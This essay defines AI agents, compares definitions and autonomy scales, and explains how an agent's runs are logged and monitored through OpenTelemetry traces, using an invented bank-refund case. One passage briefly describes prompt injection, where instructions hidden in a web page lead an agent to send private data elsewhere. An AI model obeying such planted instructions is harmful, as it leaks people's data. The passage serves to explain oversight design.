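# What counts as an AI agent, and what its design requires of monitoring

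## What an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, much as a chatbot does. In an agent, other software carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching a database or editing a file, and returns the results so that the model can choose what to do next. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, notes that no consensus definition exists, but agents usually have some independence in planning and acting over several steps.

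That independence makes agents' results harder to explain. An agent can change a customer's record or move money before anyone reads its reply, and the reply may be a single sentence. Anyone responsible for the outcome needs to know which steps the agent took to reach it.

Writers on the subject routinely say that a model "plans" or "decides". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses such verbs without implying understanding or intent. In the report, an agent "plans" if people would associate its outputs with planning had a human produced them.

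### The agent loop

At the centre of every agent is a repeated cycle, the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, the programming agent of the AI company OpenAI. Other products differ in detail, but the cycle is much the same:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may use, some facts about the environment and the user's request.
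2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments.
3. The harness runs the function. The model has no other way to reach a file, a database or a bank account.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model now reads everything it read before, plus the new result.
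5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, or until the run reaches some limit.

*How the agent loop works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a one-line message saying it has fixed the bug. The model chose each step after reading the result of the one before, rather than following an order set by a programmer.

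The loop normally stops when the model stops calling tools. This can happen because the model has finished the task, because it needs an answer from the user, or because it has wrongly judged the task complete. Developers therefore often add other stopping conditions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* mentions errors and a maximum number of turns. Anthropic's development kit accepts limits on both turns and spending, which are off unless the developer sets them. In the example above, a limit of two turns would have stopped the run after the model found the bug but before it made the edit to fix it.

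A blocked tool call, by contrast, does not usually end a run. The harness can check a call before running it and reject it, and the model then receives the rejection as if it were the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The model may therefore attempt more actions than take effect.

Anthropic uses "turn" to mean one trip round the loop, while Bolin uses it to mean everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, which might include hundreds of tool calls. A run that long can reach the limit of the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can handle at one step. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, and the model continues from that list. Anyone who wants to know what the model read before the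 replacement will need a copy of the original conversation.

### The parts

In OpenAI's guide, an agent consists of a model, its instructions and its tools. IMDA's list adds memory, planning, protocols, controls and logging. The longer list is more useful for thinking about monitoring, because something in each added component can influence an action without appearing in the final answer.

The model makes the agent's decisions. Developers write its instructions in everyday language, describing its role and what it may not do. A bank might include its whole policy on disputed payments. IMDA points out that an agent that has to follow a detailed operating procedure has few decisions left to make, while one told to use its own judgement can design its own plan.

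Planning means breaking a task into steps and revising them as results come in. It is mostly an ability of the model, which developers strengthen through training, so the only record of it may be the text the model produces while working. Some harnesses let the model record its plan separately. Codex, for instance, provides a tool used only to update a written plan.

Tools are the functions that the harness can run on the model's behalf. Some only fetch information, while others change something, for example by sending an email or updating a record. An agent's tools and their permissions determine its action-space, the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. The action-space is separate from the agent's autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to act without a person's involvement. An agent with access to a payment system has a large action-space even if a member of staff must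 approve every payment.

An agent's memory comes in two forms, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of an open-source personal agent. Short-term memory is whatever is currently in the context window. Longer-term memory is stored outside the model, in files or a database, and the harness fetches it when needed. Everything that an agent carries from one step or session to the next, in either form, is its state. Stored state lets an agent continue a task on another day, but Jin and colleagues warn that stored errors or planted content can also affect later sessions and even other users.

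Protocols are shared formats for communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed, is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find one another and pass on tasks. The agents can do this without sharing internal memory, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Both protocols have belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, since August 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*.

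The messages are simple. In an example from the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) (2026), the request names a tool, "search", and gives it one argument, the word "otters". A common format makes such requests easier to record, but it does not provide common safeguards. For example, Codex confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area of the computer, while any tool provided through MCP must enforce its own limits.

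### One request, three systems

Suppose a customer writes to her bank: "There is a £240 hotel payment on my card that I did not make. Please refund it."

A simple chatbot answers a question and then stops. It might tell a customer how to dispute a card payment and give her a telephone number, but it cannot look at her account or move any money. OpenAI's guide does not count simple chatbots as agents because the language model in them does not control the execution of any task.

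A fixed workflow can do more. A programmer at the bank has written the steps in advance: pull the amount and the merchant out of the message, look up the payment, refund it automatically if it is below £50, and otherwise put the case in a queue for staff. A language model may well do the reading in the first step, but the code sets the order of the steps, and it sends this case to the queue because £240 is more than £50. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

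An agent given the same message might first look up the payment, search for earlier disputes, or write back to ask whether anyone else uses the card. Its next step depends on what it finds. Reid and colleagues treat this loop as the test of whether a system is an agent.

An investigator who has a workflow's code and the customer's message can usually work out what happened. An agent's code contains the loop and the list of tools but not the path the agent took through them, so the only good evidence of that path is a record the system made at the time. IMDA describes most business deployments as hybrids of fixed rules and some autonomy. In these systems, a record is most needed for the stretches that the model controls.

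### A disputed payment

The bank example is invented, but its parts are ordinary. OpenAI's guide lists refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent, and it lists a "refund agent" among the specialists that another agent can call on.

The bank's dispute agent receives the customer's message and writes a short plan: find the payment, check the customer's history, decide, and pass the case on if a refund is due. It then queries the transaction database. The result shows the £240 online payment to a hotel and a smaller payment to the same hotel the year before. The agent then reads a note about the customer stored by an earlier session eight months ago. The note records that thieves had copied her card and recommends treating further disputes as probable fraud. It does not mention that the bank has since replaced the card. The agent concludes that the payment was fraudulent and hands the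 case to a refund agent with a one-line summary. This kind of handoff transfers control as well as information, so the refund agent is now in charge. It pays £240 into the account and writes to the customer: "We have refunded your disputed payment."

Suppose the customer then finds a booking confirmation in her email and tells the bank that the stay was hers after all. A reviewer who has only the final message will learn little about what happened.

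- **Planning:** the message gives no hint that the plan never included asking the hotel for its booking record.
- **Tool use:** the reviewer cannot tell from it which query the agent ran, or that the result included an earlier payment to the same hotel.
- **Memory:** the old note probably tipped the decision, yet neither its contents nor its age appears in the reply.
- **Handoff:** the refund agent wrote the message and made the payment, but it was acting on a conclusion that the dispute agent had reached.

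Reid and colleagues consulted insurers and financial firms, among others, and found that agents dealing with outsiders in mid-2026 mostly did narrow jobs under strict guardrails, which are automatic checks that can block or flag an input, an action or an output. A bank that let agents pay refunds entirely by themselves would probably be ahead of common practice. In the systems Reid and colleagues describe, a handoff often passes on all of the original context, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than a one-line summary.

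### Logging, monitoring and oversight

These three words refer to different activities, and a bank can do one without the others. People often treat them as one, and the IMDA framework lists logging and monitoring as a single component.

Logging means storing records of events, whether or not anyone reads them. In the disputed-payment case, the harness could save the plan, the database query and its result, the text of the note, the summary in the handoff and the payment instruction, each with a time and the identity of the agent responsible. Engineers usually link these entries into traces, which cover a whole run, and spans, which cover single operations within it. Reid and colleagues classify logging as a foundational control, meaning that other controls depend on what it supplies.

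Monitoring means examining an agent's behaviour, during or after a run, to detect problems. An automatic rule might flag any refund where the customer has paid the same merchant before, or an analyst might read a sample of last week's cases. Both depend on the log, or on a live feed of the same events, so neither can use information the harness didn't capture. If the log left out the database result, for example, the rule couldn't check for earlier payments.

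Oversight is the ability of responsible people to understand, approve, stop or correct what an agent does. If the flag on the £240 refund reaches an analyst who has no authority to hold a payment, the bank has monitoring but very little oversight. Oversight is also weak when a supervisor must approve each refund but sees only the amount and the customer's name, because the supervisor can stop a payment but has no good basis for deciding whether to. Reviewers in that position tend to approve whatever arrives, especially when there are many requests, which Reid and colleagues call consent fatigue.

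IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It describes arrangements in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. If the bank set that amount at £500, the refund would go out with no human involvement. Monitoring afterwards might still find the mistake, and the bank could then correct the note and try to recover the money, but it would be too late to stop the payment.

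## How companies, researchers and regulators define an AI agent

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since at least 1973 without agreeing on what it covers. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces it to a paper about "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Many companies now use the word only for systems that don't follow a script. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" could become a "noise term", and language models have since prompted more definitions.

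The definition matters for monitoring because a rule has to specify which systems it covers. Suppose the bank in the refund example requires staff to log and review the work of every AI agent. Its engineers then have to work out which of the bank's systems are agents. Some definitions depend on a system's parts, and others on what controls the order of its steps or what it can change in the world. Still others treat being an agent as a matter of degree.

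### Definitions by component

OpenAI alone has published at least six short definitions of "agent". Two are from 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of the term on his blog, recorded both. The rest come from undated guides and documentation.

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in January 2025: "AI systems that can do work for you independently".
- OpenAI's press material in October 2025: "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user".
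- The practical guide from OpenAI: "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".
- OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial: a system with "instructions", "guardrails" and "access to tools" that acts for the user.
- *Agents*, a page about OpenAI's development kit: a language model "configured with instructions, tools" and optional features such as handoffs.
- The current developer documentation from OpenAI: agents can "plan and complete tasks using tools, work with other agents" and also "maintain context across steps".

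The two definitions from 2025 require only independence. They would therefore cover a spam filter that uses a language model, since it works independently on the user's behalf, though few people would call it an agent. The definitions that list parts are easier to apply because an engineer can check whether each part is there, but the lists differ. For example, the tutorial from OpenAI includes guardrails, while *Agents* makes them optional. Only the developer documentation mentions planning, tools, state and other agents together, and because it uses the word "can", it is unclear whether a system needs all four.

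In January 2026, version 1.0 of the framework from Singapore's IMDA listed neither controls nor logging and monitoring among an agent's components. IMDA added both in version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Controls cover access restrictions, guardrails and human approvals. The logging component records actions, decisions and interactions across all the other components.

According to IMDA, an agent "usually" has the two new components, so a system without logs can still be an agent. This seems right, because otherwise a bank could keep a system outside the definition by not logging anything. The longer list is probably most useful as design advice, since a team that builds from it will plan for logging at the start.

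Security researchers tend to define agents more strictly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) requires a system to take in information from its environment, keep state across turns, carry out plans, and change its environment through tools or by communicating with other agents. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also requires lasting state, multi-step plans and tools. It adds that an agent's autonomy must permit "action without per-step human approval", which excludes some familiar products.

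### Definitions by who directs the process

Anthropic drew its line between scripted workflows and agents in December 2024. In an agent, Anthropic writes, language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". An Anthropic employee gave a shorter version in May 2025, "models using tools in a loop", and Willison has settled on something very close: "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". (An LLM is a large language model.)

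LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, described an agent in 2024 as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". Bent contrasts this with Anthropic's wording as an example of the confusion over the term. But the two definitions would probably classify most systems the same way, since both depend on whether the model or the code picks the next step. OpenAI's practical guide applies the same test.

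The line between workflows and agents is not always clear, because a model can also influence what happens next in a workflow. Anthropic lists two such patterns as workflows. In the one it calls routing, a model classifies a request and the code then sends it down one of several fixed paths. In the other, a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody specified in advance and gives them to other models. If the central model chose a bad set of subtasks, an investigator would need a record of that choice just as much as with an agent.

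The term "agentic systems" also varies in meaning. Anthropic uses it for both workflows and agents, while IMDA uses it for systems that consist of one or more agents. A rule about "agentic systems" would therefore cover the bank's scripted refund workflow under Anthropic's usage, but probably not under IMDA's.

### Definitions by effect on the world

On 8 January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public about the security of AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems whose actions "affect external state", meaning "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It generally excludes chatbots and systems that look up documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously.

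"External state" here means the condition of the outside world, such as an account balance or a customer record. It is different from the agent's own state, which the notice does not require. The notice also describes an agent as a generative model plus software that gives the model tools for "discretionary actions". To count as an agent, then, a system probably must both have a lasting effect and give its model some choice about what to do.

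This is a reasonable place to draw a line for security purposes, because a system that can't change anything can't delete a database or make a payment. But it can still leak information. Li and colleagues describe a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with outside services. When an agent has all three, instructions hidden in a web page can lead it to send private data elsewhere. For example, an assistant with read-only access to the bank's records might put a customer's account number into a web search. A log of changes would not show the leak, because no record at the bank would change.

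The notice asked for comments and created no duties. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that established security practices need adapting to deal with them.

### Definitions by degree

The 1995 edition of the best-known AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent very broadly, as anything that perceives its environment "through sensors" and acts on it "through effectors". A textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, which Willison quotes, explicitly counts worms and thermostats as agents. If a thermostat is an agent, we learn very little from calling something an agent, and it is more useful to ask how autonomous it is.

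Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. A thermostat with one fixed rule has almost no autonomy. Raji and Bashir (2026) find in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* that many writers on governance rely on this account. Autonomy in this sense is independence from the designer, not from a supervisor, so a coding assistant that reads test results and changes its approach has some autonomy even if a person approves every step.

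In 2023 Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed measuring "agenticness", the degree to which a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Its four components are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The separate grades form a profile of each system, which lets them compare systems as different as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and a Waymo self-driving car without putting them in a single ranking.

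Bent combines a threshold with a scale. To count as an agent at all, a system must make lasting changes to its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep some awareness of its environment between interactions. Only then do degrees come in, along five dimensions:

- environmental interaction, or how well the system understands and affects its surroundings;
- learning and adaptation;
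- autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside guidance;
- goal-directed behaviour;
- temporal coherence, or consistency of memory, context and intent over time.

Each dimension has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. On environmental interaction, a factory robot that picks parts using a fixed list of actions would be near the bottom, and a system that combines tools in new ways to solve an unfamiliar problem would be near the top.

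*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses the same five dimensions to organise existing tests of agents. One of these tests, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. An agent that chose well seven times out of ten, ignored a better tool twice and misused one once would score (7 − 1 − 1)/10, or 0.5. The bank could use the index to compare how well two agents choose tools, but not to judge how serious a wrong choice would be, which depends on whether the tool reads a balance or moves money.

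### Levels of autonomy

Engineers ranked machines by autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. A six-level scale for self-driving cars followed. The framework takes its own levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent, with the same model and tools at every level, that is asked to research the economic impact of generative AI.

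1. With the user as operator, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
2. With the user as collaborator, the two edit a plan together and divide the work. The user can take over any part of it.
3. With the user as consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work and asks for expertise and preferences. The user can comment or pause the agent but may have no way to take over.
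4. With the user as approver, the agent asks for permission only in specified risky situations.
5. With the user as observer, the agent works alone and the user can only watch.

Because the model and tools stay the same, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision and not simply a result of greater capability. A very capable agent can operate at level 1, and a much weaker one at level 5 if its task is simple enough.

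IMDA uses a four-level form of this scale, leaving out the consultant. At the lowest level, the human "directs and approves" every step in IMDA's version 1.0, but "reviews and approves" every action in version 1.5. The newer wording better fits a system that chooses its own next step and then waits for permission.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If the bank's dispute agent called on a refund agent, the dispute agent would be the user. The refund agent could then operate at level 4, asking the dispute agent to approve large payments, without any person being involved. A bank that reports an agent's level to its board should therefore also report who the user is.

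### Action-space and autonomy as separate axes

In describing an agent's action-space, IMDA distinguishes between tools confined to an isolated sandbox, where they can't affect other systems, and tools that can reach an organisation's internal systems or outside services. It also distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. An agent that can operate a computer's screen and browser has a very large action-space because it can do most of what a person could do at that computer.

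Autonomy is a separate matter, and Feng and colleagues give an example that shows why. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it may run all day in the background with nobody supervising it. Another agent may have many tools and ask for feedback before using them. The calculator agent has the smaller action-space and the greater autonomy. (Feng and colleagues speak of "agency" rather than action-space, and they include the capacity to form an intention, but the range of tools does the same job in their example.)

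An agent's action-space determines which systems have to supply records and how much damage one bad step can do, while its autonomy determines how many steps it may take before a person looks at any of them. Checking a sample of results might be enough for the calculator agent. For an agent that can make payments with approval, there may be few steps to check, but the bank would want to know exactly what the approver saw.

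However, writers define autonomy differently. IMDA considers both how much freedom an agent's instructions leave it and how much humans are involved, while Feng and colleagues consider only the user's involvement. A refund agent that follows a strict written procedure overnight, with no staff present, has little freedom but is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The bank would do better to record the agent's freedom and the level of human involvement separately than to label its autonomy "medium".

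The axes are also not fully independent in practice. IMDA notes that controls can limit both, since removing a tool narrows the action-space and requiring approval for its use reduces autonomy. An agent that can write and run its own code is also hard to place, because its list of tools doesn't show everything it can do.

### What each definition requires

The table below shows which definitions require an agent to have planning, tools, state or handoffs. "Yes" means a system without the feature would not count as an agent. "Mentioned" means the source lists the feature as something agents can have or usually have.

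| Definition | Date | Planning | Tools | State | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, practical guide | Undated | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, tutorial | Undated | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, developer documentation | Undated | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Anthropic | December 2024 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues | June 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Bent | August 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
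| NIST | January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Mentioned |
| IMDA, version 1.5 | May 2026 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Chu | 2026 | Yes | Yes, or contact with other agents | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these entries involve judgement. Anthropic's definition, for instance, does not mention planning, although a model that directs its own process will often plan. Feng and colleagues require only software that includes an AI model and acts within an environment, so their definition strictly requires none of the four features.

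No definition in the table makes handoffs a condition, and only three require state, so anyone who used a short definition as a checklist for logging could miss both. In the mistaken refund, the bank would probably have recorded the database query and the payment. It could easily have overlooked the eight-month-old note and the one-line summary passed between the agents, which did much to cause the mistake.

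### Three borderline systems

Borderline systems make the differences between these definitions clearer. Suppose the bank runs a search-augmented chatbot, in which code searches the bank's help pages for every question and the model answers from the results. It also runs the scripted refund workflow described earlier, in which a model reads the customer's message and code does everything else. Its engineers use a coding assistant that plans its own changes but asks for permission before every action.

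| Definition | Search-augmented chatbot | Scripted workflow | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, practical guide | Out | Out | Probably in |
| OpenAI, tutorial | Out | Probably in | In |
| Anthropic | Out | Out | In |
| Feng and colleagues | Probably in | Probably in | In |
| Bent | Out | Out | In |
| NIST | Out | Probably out | Probably in |
| IMDA, version 1.5 | Unclear | Unclear | In |
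| Li and colleagues | Out | Out | Out |

Most of the definitions exclude the chatbot. Feng and colleagues probably include it because they count fetching information from a website as an action. If a small design change let the model decide whether to search, and search again after reading the results, the chatbot would meet Anthropic's definition. It still wouldn't meet NIST's or Bent's, because it makes no lasting change to anything. A bank rule based on either of those two definitions wouldn't require anyone to log the chatbot's answers, even if a wrong answer about a deadline cost a customer her refund.

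Omitting the scripted workflow is more worrying because the workflow moves money. OpenAI's own definitions conflict on whether it is an agent. OpenAI's tutorial counts a system as an agent if it is connected to other systems and acts on the user's input, which seems to describe the workflow. The company's practical guide excludes it because the code, not the model, controls the process. The workflow meets Bent's requirement that an agent change its environment, but not the requirement that it plan.

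If the workflow fell outside the bank's rule, the bank would still have its ordinary payment records but might not have the model's output from processing the message. When the model misidentifies the merchant, the code may refund the wrong payment, and a reviewer would need that output to see why.

Most definitions count the coding assistant as an agent. It is also the clearest example of how a system can be an agent without being very autonomous. Feng and colleagues regard a system that consults its user before each action as an agent with low autonomy. The assistant's exact level of autonomy is less clear, because it plans like a level 3 agent but waits for approval like a level 1 agent.

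Li and colleagues' definition, by contrast, excludes the assistant because it needs approval at every step. If an engineer turned the approvals off during a task, the assistant would, on a strict reading, become an agent at that moment. A monitoring duty tied to this definition would then begin halfway through the task, and the log might lack the steps that led to a later mistake. Even while the approvals are on, they don't fully replace a log, because of consent fatigue.

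Calling a system an agent may not create a legal duty. The EU AI Act, for example, has no separate category for agents. But company policies and contracts can also use the word, and they would have the same gaps.

### A fixed definition or a scale

One argument for a fixed definition is that it would make research results easier to compare. Bent cites two papers at one AI conference. In one, "agents" were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they were programs that learned to play hide and seek. We can learn little about one from a result about the other. Lassiter and Bent add that unclear terms affect users. They cite a 2026 study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, or hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

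Legal certainty is probably the stronger argument. A company needs to know whether a duty applies before it deploys a system, and a regulator needs to be able to show that the company broke that duty. Raji and Bashir cite research that found no clear legal definition of agentic AI at the end of 2025, and they warn that a poor definition could lead policymakers to the wrong approach.

But under a fixed definition, a small difference in design can decide whether any duty applies at all. This may also encourage companies to avoid the definition, for example by adding an approval button that staff press automatically and then arguing that the system no longer acts without approval at each step. Fixed definitions also become outdated. Bent recounts that some older ones included mobility, or a guarantee that the agent would never knowingly communicate false information, and few of today's products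 would meet either requirement.

Describing agents by degree avoids some of these problems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that rules that ignore differences of degree will apply identical standards to very different agents, creating either unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. A scale also works better for new designs, since people can place an unfamiliar system on it without first deciding whether it belongs to a category.

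Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the field has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about an agent's level. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating that level. Certificates would give companies more certainty, but Feng and colleagues' methods for evaluating autonomy are still early ideas. If a rule applies only at level 4 and above, a small difference in assessed autonomy could determine whether an agent is subject to it.

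Bent's combination of a threshold and a scale seems sensible for research, where the main aim is to compare like with like. For monitoring, it may be better to avoid the word "agent" and base each duty on a feature of the system. The bank could require staff to keep any model output that can lead to a payment, and a copy of any stored note that a model reads before making a decision. This rule would cover the scripted workflow whether or not anyone called it an agent. It would also be longer and apply to more systems, and the bank would have to revise it when its systems gained new features.

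## How an agent's work is recorded

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) made an early case for keeping systematic records of agents' work. It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, how and why, and assesses three ways of getting it. Agent identifiers show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring checks for problems while the agent is working, and activity logs let people investigate afterwards. These measures work best together, since a log of refunds is of limited use if nobody can tell which agent issued them. The paper also discusses how such records could reduce privacy and give power to whoever holds them.

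Traces, which software engineers already used, are a suitable format for activity logs. A large website may need dozens of programs to answer one request, and engineers use traces to follow the request from one program to the next. An agent's run has a similar structure, with model calls and tool calls in place of the programs.

### Traces and spans

Each span in a trace covers one operation and normally contains:

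- a trace identifier, which is the same for every span in the run;
- its own span identifier;
- the identifier of its parent, the span that it belongs under (the first span has none);
- a start time and an end time;
- attributes, which are named values such as the name of a tool or the version of an agent.

The parent links turn a list of spans into a tree. They are needed because two agents may be working at the same time, and timestamps alone would not show which of them had requested a payment.

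Here is the disputed-payment run from the first section as a trace, with invented values. The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains shared formats for such records. "Chat" means a call to a model.

```
Trace 7c1e    Conversation conv_0412

Span  Parent  Start     End       Operation
01    none    10:02:00  10:02:24  invoke_agent dispute-agent (version 3.2)
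02    01      10:02:00  10:02:04    chat
03    01      10:02:04  10:02:05    execute_tool find_payments
04    01      10:02:05  10:02:08    chat
05    01      10:02:08  10:02:09    search_memory
06    01      10:02:09  10:02:14    chat
07    01      10:02:14  10:02:24    invoke_agent refund-agent (version 1.8)
08    07      10:02:14  10:02:17      chat
09    07      10:02:17  10:02:19      execute_tool pay_refund
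10    07      10:02:19  10:02:24      chat
```

A reviewer can start from the payment, span 09, and follow the parent links upwards. Version 3.2 of the dispute agent called version 1.8 of the refund agent, which made the payment. The dispute agent queried the payments database, searched its memory and then passed the case on. No span shows a request to the hotel for its booking record, so the agent probably never made one, although the software may have failed to record its use of that tool.

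The trace above contains no text that the agents read or wrote. The next table compares it with a trace of the same run that includes the text.

| Question | Without content | With content |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent made the payment? | Refund agent, version 1.8 | The same |
| Did either agent contact the hotel? | No recorded call | The same |
| How much did the refund agent pay? | Unknown | £240 |
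| What did the database return? | Unknown | The disputed payment and an earlier one to the same hotel |
| What was in the old note? | Unknown | The card theft, and advice to treat further disputes as probable fraud |
| What did the refund agent know about the case? | Unknown | A one-line summary |

The bank could find the amount in its ordinary payment records, but it would probably have no other source for the one-line summary. If an employee had since edited or deleted the note, its original wording would be lost too.

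### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's transport format lets one company's software send traces to another's. But Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can both use the format correctly and still give the same operation different names. The project therefore also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, OpenTelemetry set up a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group first covered only model calls and later added agents, MCP tool calls and content capture.

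OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes two operations on agents. `create_agent` records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service, and `invoke_agent` records one use of an agent. A companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, adds `execute_tool`, which records one run of a tool.

The conventions give each attribute a requirement level, and few are compulsory. Every `invoke_agent` span must include the names of the operation and the model's provider. The agent's identifier is compulsory only where it applies, and its version only where the software has one available. On an `execute_tool` span, only the operation's name is always compulsory. The tool's name is only "recommended", so a span could follow the conventions and show only that an agent had used some tool.

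Recording the agent's version is particularly useful after a fault. If the bank corrects the dispute agent's instructions and releases them as version 3.3, a reviewer can find every refund made under the old instructions. This works only if staff change the version number whenever they change the instructions, because the number is whatever the application supplies.

Models also change, often without any action by the deployer. The conventions have separate attributes for the requested model and the model that replied. In OpenTelemetry's example, a request for "gpt-4" gets a reply from "gpt-4-0613". The provider's name is less reliable, because several providers accept requests in OpenAI's format and the recording software may name the wrong one.

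The conversation identifier links runs that belong to the same exchange. When the customer writes back about her booking confirmation, her message starts a new trace, but that trace can have the same identifier as the earlier one, `conv_0412`. A reviewer could not use the identifier to find the session that produced the old note eight months earlier, because that was a different conversation. The conventions require the identifier only when it is available, and a bank that manages its own conversation history may have to add it to the spans itself.

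### What a conforming trace may omit

The conventions treat the text that passes through an agent differently from the facts about its operations, making standing instructions, messages to and from the model, tool arguments and tool results "opt-in". OpenTelemetry advises makers of recording software not to capture instructions or messages by default, because they are often large and may contain sensitive information. The main evidence in the refund case would therefore be missing unless someone at the bank had chosen to record it.

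This default is sensible for finding out why an agent is slow, but much less suitable for investigating why it paid the wrong person. A bank that has adopted OpenTelemetry should therefore check what its traces contain, since the trace without content in the table above would still conform to OpenTelemetry.

There are three options for content:

1. The software records none of it, which is the default.
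2. The software records it on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or are already satisfied, as they might be in a test system.
3. The software stores it elsewhere and puts a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes.

The third option would probably suit the bank best, because its engineers could see the timings of every run while only investigators could open the customer's messages. However, the April 2026 text of the conventions still listed a common format for the references as future work. If a bank changes its tracing supplier, the new supplier's software might therefore be unable to follow the old references.

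Even when content capture is on, the record may be incomplete. The conventions allow software to filter or shorten messages, and they advise against recording full tool definitions by default because these can be long. Without the definitions, a reviewer who sees that the dispute agent never contacted the hotel can't tell whether it had a tool for doing so. An unused tool would suggest a problem with the model or its instructions, while a missing tool would suggest a gap in the design.

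Sampling also creates gaps, because engineers often store only a fraction of all traces to save money. If the bank kept one trace in ten at random, there would be a 90% chance that it had no trace of a particular refund. The conventions allow engineers to store content independently of sampling, so the bank could keep the text of every run even if it discarded most of the spans, but for payments it would be simpler to keep every trace.

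### Are the conventions stable?

In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to their own repository so that they could change independently of the rest, according to Wang. The repository's front page listed no releases in June, and Wang found none on 21 August. Wang also reports that the conventions are still labelled "Development", as they were before the move. Business Tech Navigator, a technology site, reports that the group has released a stable specification there, but this is probably wrong, at least for the period up to late August, because the evidence from the repository is more direct.

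OpenTelemetry's older reference page, *Gen AI*, shows that the project has already replaced several attribute names, including `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`, which became `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process.) A monitoring rule that searches for the old name will find nothing in traces that use the new one, and it may not produce an error.

OpenTelemetry has tried to prevent sudden changes of this kind. Software that uses version 1.36.0 or earlier of its conventions should keep producing its existing format until someone switches on the newer one. Two agents at the same bank may therefore use different names for the same thing, so it would help the bank to store the version of the conventions with each trace.

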